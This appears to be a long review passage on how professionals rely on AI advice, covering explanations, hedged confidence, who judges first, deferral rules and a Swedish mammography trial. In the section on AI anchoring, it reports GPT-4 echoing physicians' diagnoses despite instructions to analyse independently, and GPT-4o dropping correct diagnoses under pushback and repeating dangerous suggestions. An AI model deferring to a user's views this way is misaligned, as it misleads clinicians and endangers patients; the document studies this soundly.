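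*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues, provides the best recent evidence that explanations can help. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. People who also read its explanations scored 72.5 per cent. They accepted 89.2 per cent of the AI's correct answers and answered correctly on 47.5 per cent of the questions it got wrong, both the highest rates of any group.

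An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each sentence of an explanation against the text. That fits the cost-benefit account, but the experiment did not test the account directly because it did not vary how hard checking was. Explanations written by human experts helped much less, with a score of 55.5 per cent. Participants rated the AI's explanations as clearer, which may be part of the reason. Even with the AI's explanations, participants accepted more than half of its errors.

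The same paper warns against generalising from one task. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a blog post, reports that in another experiment people recovered from 16.2 per cent of the AI's errors when they read its explanations, against 37.5 per cent when they saw its estimated probability of being right. The first version of the paper presented explanations as a trap, but the August 2026 revision reports that the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055) and concludes that no kind of support works best everywhere.

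### Tests with doctors

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. A study by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, only partly supports this. Primary care physicians and lay people were asked to diagnose skin diseases from images. Some saw only an AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation written by a language model or pictures of similar cases.

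*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6 per cent if they saw only its prediction and by 21.1 per cent if they also read an explanation. When the AI was right, explanations helped them more than any other format did. With explanations, then, they followed the AI more closely whether it was right or wrong. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when these were vague or generic.

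The physicians resisted wrong advice much better. Their accuracy improved by 25.8 per cent with the bare prediction and by 17.7 per cent with the written explanation. Zewe reports that they did best without an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that explanations harmed them. Physicians who read explanations were also more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. That could help in practice, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

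The two groups may differ because physicians can check an explanation more easily. If it mentions an irregular border, a physician can look at the image and check this in seconds, while a lay person may not know what to look for. If so, expertise would protect people only where it gives them something to check the explanation against. This would also explain why the experts in the MIT Solve experiment deferred as much as other screeners on matters of opinion.

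Two trials, both far too small to settle anything, suggest explanations that could serve clinicians better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a research review, describes one with ten participants in which the system presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Accuracy improved, and participants' trust better matched the system's reliability. In the other trial, 16 participants saw similar past cases instead of highlighted regions and became more accurate, especially the specialists.

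The review rates a study of 118 people as its strongest evidence. Participants preferred altered images, which showed what would have changed the AI's prediction, to the usual highlighting. The altered images scored higher on measures including trust and satisfaction. But as the preferences for reasoning formats show, people can be satisfied with a display that does not help them find errors.

### Stated uncertainty

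An AI's answers can also include expressions of doubt. These are useful only if they appear more often when the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong and hedges on 30. If 15 of the wrong answers are among those 30, a professional who checks only the hedged answers will find 15 errors. If the hedges fall at random, the professional will find about six, the same as from checking a random 30 answers. If the AI hedges on everything, professionals will trust its good and bad answers less and won't be able to tell which ones to check.

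Park and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone by randomly giving each piece of reasoning a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "possibly", while confident ones used words such as "definitely" and "without doubt". Readers reported an error in 50.4 per cent of hedged examples, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system hardly changed.

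Confident wording therefore made people less suspicious. It is less clear whether they also became less accurate, because these averages appear to include examples without errors, where any reported error is a false alarm. This matters in practice because the models in the study used words of certainty more often than hedges by default.

In the LSAT experiment, participants who saw the AI's estimated probability of being right did no better than those who saw only its answer, scoring 47.0 per cent compared with 48.5 per cent. A reader may learn from a probability when to be careful, but it does not help her work out the right answer. The physicians who saw traffic-light ratings in the trial by Qazi and colleagues may have gained more because they had the training to find a mistake once they knew where one was likely.

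What the uncertainty is about also matters. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, cite a study of programmers by Vasconcelos and colleagues that compared two ways of highlighting AI-suggested code. Highlighting the parts that the model had generated with low probability was less useful than highlighting the parts a programmer would probably need to edit. A model may assign a low probability to a variable name because another name would work just as well, and may assign a high probability to a wrong formula.

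A lawyer has reason to trust all of an AI-drafted memo less if it comes with the note "I am not sure about this memo". But if the note is "I could not find out whether the 2019 amendment is in force", she knows what to look up and can rely on the rest if it holds up.

### Persuading a reader and helping her verify

An explanation that only persuades makes people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. One that helps people check the answers should make them accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. Override rates, total agreement, and ratings of trust or clarity cannot show which kind of explanation people were given.

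*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) applied this standard to people who had no means of checking the answer. Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards made them accept more answers, both right and wrong. Only "dual" explanations, which argued for and against the answer, improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An argument against the answer gives readers an objection they might not have thought of, which is what people who cannot check the answer most lack. By contrast, Conklin and North cite a study in which highlighted passages helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones more persuasive.

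More frequent overrides do not prove that an explanation helps. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" than when it highlighted words about the job. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. The explanation gave them reason to distrust the AI's method but did not help them judge whether the person was a professor.

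Readers who can't check anything in an explanation have to judge the adviser by its record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models could persuade people to accept false answers to scientific reasoning questions. Participants who had learned from an outside source how a model had performed before relied more on models that had been helpful than on those that had not, though their judgement was still far from perfect. Many professionals get such feedback late or never; a caseworker, for example, may not learn for years whether a child was in danger.

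An explanation is useful to a caseworker when it leads her to evidence outside the model. If the explanation for a family's high risk score is "concerning patterns in the history", she can only agree or disagree. If it lists the three dated reports behind the score, she can open them in a few minutes and may find that two of them concern another family with the same name.

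## Who judges first, the professional or the AI

A professional can read an AI's answer before or after she forms her own view of a case. Reading it first may anchor her judgement, but if she answers first, she may stick to a mistake when the AI is right. An organisation can choose the order when it sets up the software. Researchers have compared the options, mostly with doctors.

### Three workflows

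Suppose a hospital gives a doctor a language model to help her diagnose a patient with fever and joint pain. It could arrange the work in three ways:

| Step | AI first | Professional first | Both separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI analyses the case | The doctor records her diagnosis | The AI analyses the case, and the software hides its answer |
| 2 | The doctor reads the AI's answer along with the case | The AI analyses the case | The doctor records her diagnosis |
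| 3 | The doctor decides | The doctor reads the AI's answer and keeps or changes her own | The software shows where the two answers differ, and the doctor or a colleague decides |

When the AI judges first, nobody learns what the doctor would have concluded alone. When the doctor judges first, her opinion is independent, but the AI's may not be if she types her diagnosis into the same conversation as the patient's details. Agreement reflects two independent opinions only in the third workflow.

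### Early experiments with answering first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forms of cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

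When the AI was wrong, participants in these three groups picked its wrong ingredient 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. The three groups found the right ingredient in 27 per cent of these cases, compared with 8 per cent for the people who saw both at once. But people who had no AI found it in 49 per cent of the same cases, so forcing removed only part of the harm.

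Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals (57 per cent right against 56). Participants probably also followed good advice a little less often. The three forms of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a simple delay.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran a similar test with experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the image, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. The table gives their accuracy on the findings that radiologists tend to agree about, where the correct answer is most certain.

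| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown with the image | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist answered first | 94% | 66% |

Answering first lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. At those rates, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong about more than a third of the findings. With so few radiologists, the differences could be due to chance, but the calculation shows why answering first looks bad on average when the AI is accurate.

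The radiologists who answered first also revised only 5 per cent of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer may have made them treat the case as settled.

Cognitive forcing has failed in other studies too, including the heart-sound experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent. Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, and the failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

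### From free use to a fixed procedure

Doctors who consult a chatbot often follow no set order. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind of use, run in late 2023. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 however they liked, alongside their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored far below the model alone and only two percentage points higher than those without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference ran from −4 to 8 points, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

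Goh and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that physicians had written poor prompts, anchored on their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. In a British replication, *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning*, physicians put only 30 per cent of the case questions to the model, which points to a simpler explanation. Access to the model raised their scores from 66.3 to 73.7 per cent, but they still scored 21 points below the model alone.

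Letting physicians use a model freely has also helped with decisions about how to treat and manage patients. In the trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

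Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh's six diagnostic cases and scoring scheme but gave physicians a set procedure. They wrote a long prompt that made GPT-4 analyse each case, list where its analysis agreed with and differed from the physician's, and criticise each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with GPT-4.

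Seventy US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training, completed 254 cases. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group consulted the system from the start. The 43 in the professional-first group wrote their own answers using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, pasted the case and what they had written into the system, and then kept or revised their answers. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from. Fifteen points were for a list of possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, and four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps.

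| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Professional first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives a score of 90 per cent for the AI alone. This is probably the rounded median, which the text reports as 89.5 per cent. The 87 per cent figure appears to be the mean and is fairer to compare with the other scores. By either measure, the physicians did no better with the AI than the AI did alone. The AI's score is based on only 30 graded answers, and the difference between it and the assisted physicians' score was not statistically significant.

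The 75 per cent comes from the professional-first group's first answers, so the rise to 82 compares the same people before and after they consulted the AI. They also saw each case twice, which might have helped a little by itself. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only gaps of about ten points or more.

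However, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher, or about a third of a point out of four, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. The AI scored well by itself, so a physician who simply copied it would also have scored well. The scores therefore do not distinguish better reasoning from greater deference among the AI-first physicians.

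In the professional-first group, scores on these decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases after the physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12 (8 per cent), nearly always by one point. Everett and colleagues could count these drops only because the physicians had recorded an answer before consulting the AI. The AI may have done as much damage in the AI-first group, but those physicians had no earlier answer to compare.

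Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over Goh's trial to the collaborative design. That is plausible, but their trial had no comparison group using ordinary ChatGPT. Their participants also had more experience with language models than Goh's, and the British physicians benefited without a special design.

### When the AI anchors on the doctor

GPT-4 had instructions to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's, but a researcher running the sessions noticed that it seemed not to do so. Everett and colleagues therefore examined 29 professional-first cases in which the physician had listed three possible diagnoses, and found that the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three in 48 per cent of them.

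Some overlap is natural, because a competent doctor and AI will often suggest the same diseases. To estimate how much, the researchers compared physicians' lists with the AI's answers to the same cases in the AI-first group, where it had not seen a physician's list. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's answer in only 3 per cent of those cases. For next steps, the answers overlapped completely in 52 per cent of cases when the AI had seen the physician's answer and 24 per cent when it had not.

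The researchers thought of this check only after the trial, and it covered two of the six patients, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The AI also listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat the physician's three and add two of its own. Still, a 45-point gap is hard to explain unless the physician's list influenced the AI's.

Agreement is much less reassuring when the professional's answer influences the AI's. Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. The AI will contradict 16 of the doctor's 20 mistakes, and when the two agree they will be right 94 per cent of the time. If the AI instead copies the doctor's answers to half of the questions, it will contradict only eight of her mistakes, and when they agree they will be right 86 per cent of the time. They will also agree more often, so she will probably feel more confident.

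Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's notes affect AI diagnoses in 61 published hospital cases. They used eight models, some set to reason for different lengths of time, which made 21 versions in total. Each version analysed every case once alone, once with an expert's notes, and once with notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis. With the expert's notes, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though much of this gain may have been copying, since the notes contained the answer. The misleading notes lowered the rate by 5.4 points.

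Results varied widely around that average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting lost nothing. Some misleading notes also proposed steps that could kill the patient. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of these steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11 per cent. The older model used in Everett's trial may therefore have been more easily influenced than later ones, but every version tested moved its list of diagnoses towards the expert's.

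A model that is less likely to adopt a doctor's mistakes may also be less likely to accept her corrections. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with AI models about diagnoses. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 97 per cent of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering did so only 6 to 7 per cent of the time, but when they were wrong and the clinician was right, they changed their answer about 27 per cent of the time.

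### Keeping the two answers separate

The surest way to keep the doctor's view from influencing the AI's answer is to have the AI answer before it receives that view. The software would send the model only the patient's details, store its answer, and show it to the doctor only after she had entered her own diagnosis. Telling the model to ignore her diagnosis is a weaker safeguard, because the diagnosis would still be in the text the model uses to generate its answer. The software could later ask the model to compare the two answers. If the model then favoured her diagnosis, the doctor could still look at its original answer.

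Neither group in Everett's trial worked this way, because either the professional or the AI always saw the other's answer before answering. The software should also show the comparison itself rather than leave it to the model, since GPT-4 omitted it in 10 per cent of cases where the professional answered first.

Lopez and colleagues found a partial remedy for cases where the doctor's view has to come first. They added a sentence to the clinician's notes in which she admitted she was unsure of her reasoning. In the three models they tried it on, this largely or wholly restored how often the model listed the correct diagnosis after misleading notes, and the models still benefited from expert notes. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

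*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a version of the third workflow. One person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The simulation used about 41,000 judgements from ten existing datasets, including ones on skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and the detection of faked videos. This workflow was more accurate than giving one person AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

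The gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. The table shows how often each arrangement reached the right answer in those cases.

| | AI right (21 of every 100 cases) | AI wrong (13 of every 100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, deciding separately | 71% | 47% |

Of the 34 disputed cases in every 100, the advised person would get about 18 right and the second person about 21. Like the veterinary radiologists, people who had already formed a view mostly kept it. This protected them from bad advice but also kept them from using good advice. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, but when the AI was wrong, she often made the same mistake, probably because some cases mislead both people and AI systems.

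The method therefore does worse than ordinary advice on the AI's errors, which a human reviewer is supposed to catch. The AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases, and in ten of those the first person had made the same mistake, so no second person reviewed the case. The method also needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Some of the gain may come from adding another person, as Berger and colleagues did not give the advised professionals a colleague to consult. A real tiebreaker would also know that the case was disputed and might judge it differently.

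Separate judgement is not always best either. In a dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent. Berger and colleagues calculate that people who took more of the AI's advice could have matched or beaten the tiebreaker method.

### Later studies of timing

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025) provides the clearest recent evidence for answering first. Physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud, and they were most accurate when AI advice came after their own diagnosis. They were less accurate when it came with the clinical information, and least accurate with no AI. Those who answered first studied the case more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling right advice from wrong and gained more from good advice that contradicted them, unlike the veterinary radiologists. Thinking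 aloud, which doctors seldom do at work, may have helped them reconsider.

The best order may also depend on how difficult the case is. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Answering before they saw the AI's answer helped in cases of medium difficulty but could lower performance in hard ones. The researchers attribute the lower performance to professional identity, arguing that senior experts resist an AI that openly contradicts a judgement they have just made. When the AI's answer came with the video, the doctors resisted it less, but the risk of automation bias in easy cases was higher.

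Other evidence favours using the AI from the start. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who consulted an AI during diagnosis did as well as those who answered first, and sometimes better, though the answer-first group had only five junior specialists. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' review of 52 healthcare studies, which found that considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment worked better than passing cases between the person and the AI in sequence. Those hand-offs may not have included a recorded first answer, so the review tests answering first only loosely.

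Two laboratory experiments with teams help explain the conflicting results. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* reports that teams predicted better when an algorithm's advice came early, because they adopted it more readily. They also put less effort into working out together how the parts of the problem were related. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made their performance worse. Early advice seems to increase reliance on the AI, which helps or harms depending on how good the AI is.

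A chatbot can also supply facts instead of a verdict. In the experiment in *It Depends on the Timing*, each member of a team had part of the information needed to make a decision about a new product, and a chatbot shared some critical facts. Teams made better decisions when the chatbot shared these facts in the first half of the discussion. A hospital could let an AI retrieve test results and earlier records at the start, and hold back its diagnosis until the doctor has recorded hers.

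### Whether a first answer is worth the effort

In Everett's trial, cases took 57 seconds longer on average when the physician judged before the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. At that rate, a doctor with 20 such cases a day would lose about half an hour. The veterinary radiologists took just over three minutes per image in either order, so having the professional judge first does not always take longer.

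If the AI is usually right, the time a professional spends answering first improves accuracy only slightly on average. It may help more when the AI fails, although the heart-sound experiment shows that even this is uncertain. Answering first also gives the professional regular practice. Berger and colleagues cite research in which people learned better with AI if they first tried to solve a problem themselves, but this does not establish that experienced professionals would keep their skills.

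An early answer from the AI can also hide doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35 per cent of the time without AI advice, but only 1 per cent of the time with it. With advice and money at stake, they declined 7 per cent of the time. A doctor who would have written "unclear, ask a specialist" may instead adopt the AI's diagnosis, and her colleagues won't know that she was unsure.

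The most dependable benefit of having professionals answer before they consult the AI is the record it leaves. An organisation can see how often its staff change their answers afterwards and, once the outcome is known, whether the changes were improvements. Answering first is therefore worth requiring in at least some cases, even if it does not raise accuracy, especially while an AI is new or after an update. The record is less informative if the AI has seen the professional's answer, so the software should not show it to the AI.

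*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that would hide the language model until the accountant had recorded an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 per cent. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or entrench a wrong first estimate. If an accountant valued a doubtful debt at £40,000 and changed it to £70,000 after reading the model's answer, an auditor could at least ask her which piece of evidence had changed her mind.

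## Which cases are sent to the professional

The order of judgement matters only in cases that a professional sees. An organisation could let the AI decide some cases alone and send only the rest to its staff. Adding a person does not by itself improve the results, although sending every case to a person looks safer.

### What adding a person does

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI's help. To average results from different tasks, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' g.

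People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. However, they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended on who was better to begin with and on the kind of task:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
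| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. When it was identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

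Wilson and colleagues warn that improved models may therefore lead to poorer outcomes. The figures do not establish that, because they compare the team's score with the AI's, which also rises. If a model's accuracy rises from 70 to 90 per cent and the team's from 84 to 87, the team now does worse than the model but makes fewer mistakes than before.

Most of these experiments used older AI that classified things or made predictions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI's own score, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked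 only small samples, so individual figures may contain errors, but the overall pattern matches the earlier analysis.

Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments with a fixed division of work, too few to show an effect.

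People can still add something despite these averages. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone. The doctors and models made different errors, which partly cancelled out. The study pooled separate answers, so no doctor had to decide how much to trust the AI.

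### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own

That decision is difficult even for specialists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a finding was present, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists.

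When the radiologists saw the clinical history, which the AI did not have, their estimates moved 4 per cent closer to the specialists'. Seeing the AI's estimates moved theirs 18 per cent closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, because accuracy improved in some cases and fell in others. It improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and fell when the AI's estimate was in the middle. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed the accuracy of those who were already confident that nothing was there.

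Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. The first mistake alone would only have reduced the AI's benefit, but counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist perform worse than she would alone.

Suppose 20 per cent of patients have a certain finding, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI also reports 60 per cent because of the same shadow, so it adds nothing and she should stay at 60. But if she treats its estimate as independent evidence, she will multiply her own odds by six, because 1.5 to 1 is six times the initial odds of 1 to 4. That gives 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI's evidence only about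 a quarter of its full weight and slightly discounted their own. With those weights, she would end up at about 70 per cent, which is still too high.

Still, 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the AI. They had seen only 50 example cases beforehand, so longer experience might help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), which examined real diagnoses of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), found that patterns of agreement with the AI changed over time, and interprets this as active judgement rather than passive acceptance. This is somewhat reassuring, but active judgement can also be wrong, as it often was in the X-ray experiment.

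Agarwal and colleagues calculated which arrangement would be best for each case, given how these radiologists behaved. They found that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's estimate. If the radiologists had combined their own assessments with the AI's estimates correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the X-ray study, have urged hospitals to consider a similar division of labor, according to *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* in Radiology Business.

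### A rule for dividing the cases

*Deferral* is a rule by which the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. The aim is to send a case to a person only when this costs less than leaving it to the AI. For a case x, let a(x) be the probability that the AI is wrong and h(x) the probability that the professional is wrong. Let L be the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. The system should send her the case if

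h(x) × L + c < a(x) × L

Dividing by L and rearranging gives a(x) − h(x) > c/L. If an error costs £1,000 and a review costs £20, a case is sent to the professional only when the AI's chance of error is more than two percentage points higher than the professional's. If a missed disease costs more than a false alarm, each side of the formula needs a separate term for each kind of error.

The simplest version uses a confidence threshold and assumes that the professional is equally likely to be wrong on every case. If she is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the costs are as above, the AI should send her every case in which its chance of error exceeds 12 per cent, meaning its confidence is below 88 per cent. This requires only a well-calibrated confidence score and the professional's average error rate. But the assumption is often false, because some cases, such as blurred scans, are hard for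 everyone.

*Learning to defer* replaces the average with a prediction for each case. Developers train a model on past cases for which they have the AI's answer, the professional's answer and the correct answer, so that it can predict where she tends to do better than the AI. It might learn, for example, that she reads blurred scans well but misses rare bone tumours. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, name Mozannar and Sontag (2020) among those who developed this approach. The approach needs many of her past decisions, including some on cases that the AI finds easy, and the model may need retraining when a colleague replaces her. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) offers a related method for finding groups of cases that algorithms cannot tell apart but a person might. The researchers tried it on chest X-rays, where the algorithms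 competed well with radiologists overall, to find the groups in which a radiologist's opinion still added something.

Much depends on the professional. For example, an AI might handle 1,000 cases and be correct in 98 per cent of the 800 easy ones and 83 per cent of the 200 hard ones. A professional could take over the hard ones.

| Who decides the hard cases | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | Total right |
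|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 784 | 166 | 950 |
| A professional who gets 90% of them right | 784 | 180 | 964 |
| A professional who gets 75% of them right | 784 | 150 | 934 |

The first professional prevents a net 14 errors in 200 reviews, or about one in every 14 reviews. At ten minutes per review, preventing each error takes nearly two and a half hours of work. A hospital would gladly spend that time to avoid a missed cancer, but a company might not spend it to avoid a misfiled invoice.

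The second professional makes the results worse, and her overall record might not show it. If she got all 800 easy cases right when working alone, she would score 950 out of 1,000, the same as the AI. The organisation has to know how well she does on the kind of case it sends her.

Deferral leaves people the difficult cases, as automation did in the plants Bainbridge described, but it at least requires evidence that people handle those cases better than the machine does. No human is involved in the 800 easy cases.

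### A test of the rule

The formula treats the professional's accuracy as fixed, but people may work less carefully or change their minds when they see an AI's answer. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked people online to judge whether factual statements were true after showing them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. For each estimate x, they recorded V(x), the share of statements people judged correctly, which includes any effect of seeing the estimate.

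If an AI's estimates are well calibrated, its answer is right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false". Leaving aside the time people spend, the AI should therefore decide alone wherever the larger probability exceeds V(x). When the estimates were close to 0 or 1, people did significantly worse than they would have done by following the AI. The researchers concluded that the AI should decide those cases and leave the uncertain ones to people.

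In a second experiment, the researchers tested five arrangements and predicted the accuracy of each to within 1.6 percentage points. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about worked best, and showing people its estimate in the remaining cases made no detectable difference. When people had to decide every case, they did better with the AI's estimate than without it, and a three-level version, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact figure.

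Like the radiologists, these participants underused the AI, but apparently for a different reason. They gave its estimates roughly the right weight but trusted their own information too much. They were not professional fact-checkers, and they had no private information comparable to a patient's history.

The advantage of deferral may also shrink as models improve. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. If the same pattern holds in other fields, accuracy alone will justify fewer and fewer human reviews, except where the professional knows something that the AI does not.

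### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening provides the best evidence from real work. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority of women screened do not have cancer and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial, described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

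The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of women received each score. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In earlier studies, 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening were in that top tenth. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images without help and then looked at the software's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the top 1 per cent for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

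The figures on workload and detection come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (2025), and those on interval cancers and accuracy from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

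| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

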